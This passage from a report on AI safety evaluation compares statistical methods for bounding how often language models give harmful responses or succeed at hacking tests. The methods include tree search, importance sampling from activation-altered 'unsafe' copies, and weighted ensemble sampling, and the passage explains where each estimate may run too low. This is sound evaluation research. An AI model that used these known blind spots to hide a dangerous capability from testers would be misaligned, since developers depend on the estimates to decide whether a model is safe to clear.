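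In one experiment with a small Llama model and a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, which gave a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0% to 4.9%. The tree search showed that the probability of a harmful response was at least one in 1.7 million. For Phi-4, the best lower bound was about 3 in 100 trillion. A harmful response that rare would be unlikely to occur even in years of heavy use.

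The result depends on the program that classifies responses as harmful. In three of the four experiments, this program checked for words on a list, so a response containing any of them counted as harmful, whether or not it would have helped anybody. The method also covers only one prompt at a time.

The more serious limit for ruling out a capability is that the new guarantee is a lower bound. The paper's upper bounds are ordinary Clopper-Pearson limits from sampling. In principle, the same tree could give an upper bound by adding up the probabilities of complete harmless responses and subtracting the total from 1. But a response of 128 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of about one in 700,000, so the search would have to cover an enormous number of responses before the upper bound fell noticeably below 100%.

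### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to harmful text. They alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample responses from it, and weight each harmful response by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version)

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples. If 100 of 500 samples are harmful, and each is a thousand times as probable under the unsafe version as under the original, each has a weight of 0.001 and the estimate is 100 × 0.001/500, or 0.02%. At that rate, 500 responses sampled from the original model would include no harmful ones about 90% of the time.

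Angell and colleagues tested this method on five models with the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. Most estimates from 1,000 weighted samples closely matched the rates observed in 10,000 ordinary ones, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to only 1.6% of the prompts when it answered each once with its most probable wording, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt.

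The method requires that the unsafe version can produce every response that the original can. The estimate is then right on average, but it can still be too low nearly every time. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful response, each with a probability of 0.01%. The unsafe version gives the first kind often and the second kind once in a million samples. With 500 samples, there is a 99.95% chance of missing the second kind, and the estimate is then about 0.01% instead of the true 0.02%. In the remaining cases, a single response with a weight of 100 raises the estimate above 20%. In practice, the method therefore relies on the stronger condition that the unsafe version produces every important kind of harmful response reasonably often.

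The comparison with 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes to a prompt's wording could shift the probability by several powers of ten, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

### Keeping the runs that get furthest

Højmark and colleagues suggested replacing milestones with established methods for simulating rare events, such as weighted ensemble sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) has since applied that method to text. It samples from the original model, without needing an unsafe version of it, and regularly moves the sampling budget towards partial responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

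The usual way to estimate a success rate too low to observe directly is to copy promising runs and divide each run's statistical weight among its copies. If a run with a weight of 1 becomes ten copies, each has a weight of 0.1, so a success by one copy counts as a tenth of a success. The estimate is right on average even if the measure of promise is poor, and the method doesn't require a fixed route to success. For a hacking test, the developer would have to save and copy a practice network partway through an attempt. The method could still miss a route that looks unpromising until the last step.

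Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a related method to find prompts that make a model write at extreme length or repeat itself. They run a batch of prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, generate variations whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, four rounds reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary interfaces.

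The method assumes that severity comes in degrees and that the variations reach all the extreme prompts. The estimate also applies only to an artificial distribution of prompts, which Eshra and colleagues build from another model's vocabulary. They say their probabilities are meant for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Work on these methods is recent. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) described the field in February as still in its infancy.

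### Which methods give an upper bound

| Method | Assumption that replaces runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones, some successes | One fixed route, and prepared starts as good as real ones | Point estimate, usually too low |
| Milestones, all failures | The same, and a fixed limit on each step's rate whatever happened before | Upper bound, if the assumptions hold |
| Expert choice | Fixed factors match the model's own chances | Point estimate, often far too low |
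| Tail extrapolation | The line continues, and prompts come from the same source | Forecast, too low about a third of the time |
| Tree search | The harm checker is right | Lower bound |
| Importance sampling | The unsafe version covers every important kind of harm | Point estimate, may be too low |
| Copying promising runs | The search reaches every important route | Point estimate, may be too low |

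Only the all-failures version of the milestone method gives an upper bound far below the one that the same number of full attempts would support, but its assumptions are hard to defend for a model that can improvise.

Importance sampling can be made safe, but then it loses its advantage. The developer could draw half its samples from the original model and half from the unsafe version, and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the mixture, so that no weight exceeds 2. But by the rule of three, 500 samples could miss a kind of harmful response that makes up 0.6% of the mixture. If only the original model produces it, its true probability under that model could be 1.2%. Sampling 500 responses from the original model alone would have given a bound of 0.6%.

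The point estimates are more useful for detecting danger than for ruling it out. Milestone estimates tend to be too low, so an estimate above the developer's threshold is a good reason to withhold clearance, even if every full attempt has failed. If the estimate is 0.2% and the threshold is 1%, the developer would still need to justify clearance with the 299 full attempts or an argument that no other route into the network exists.
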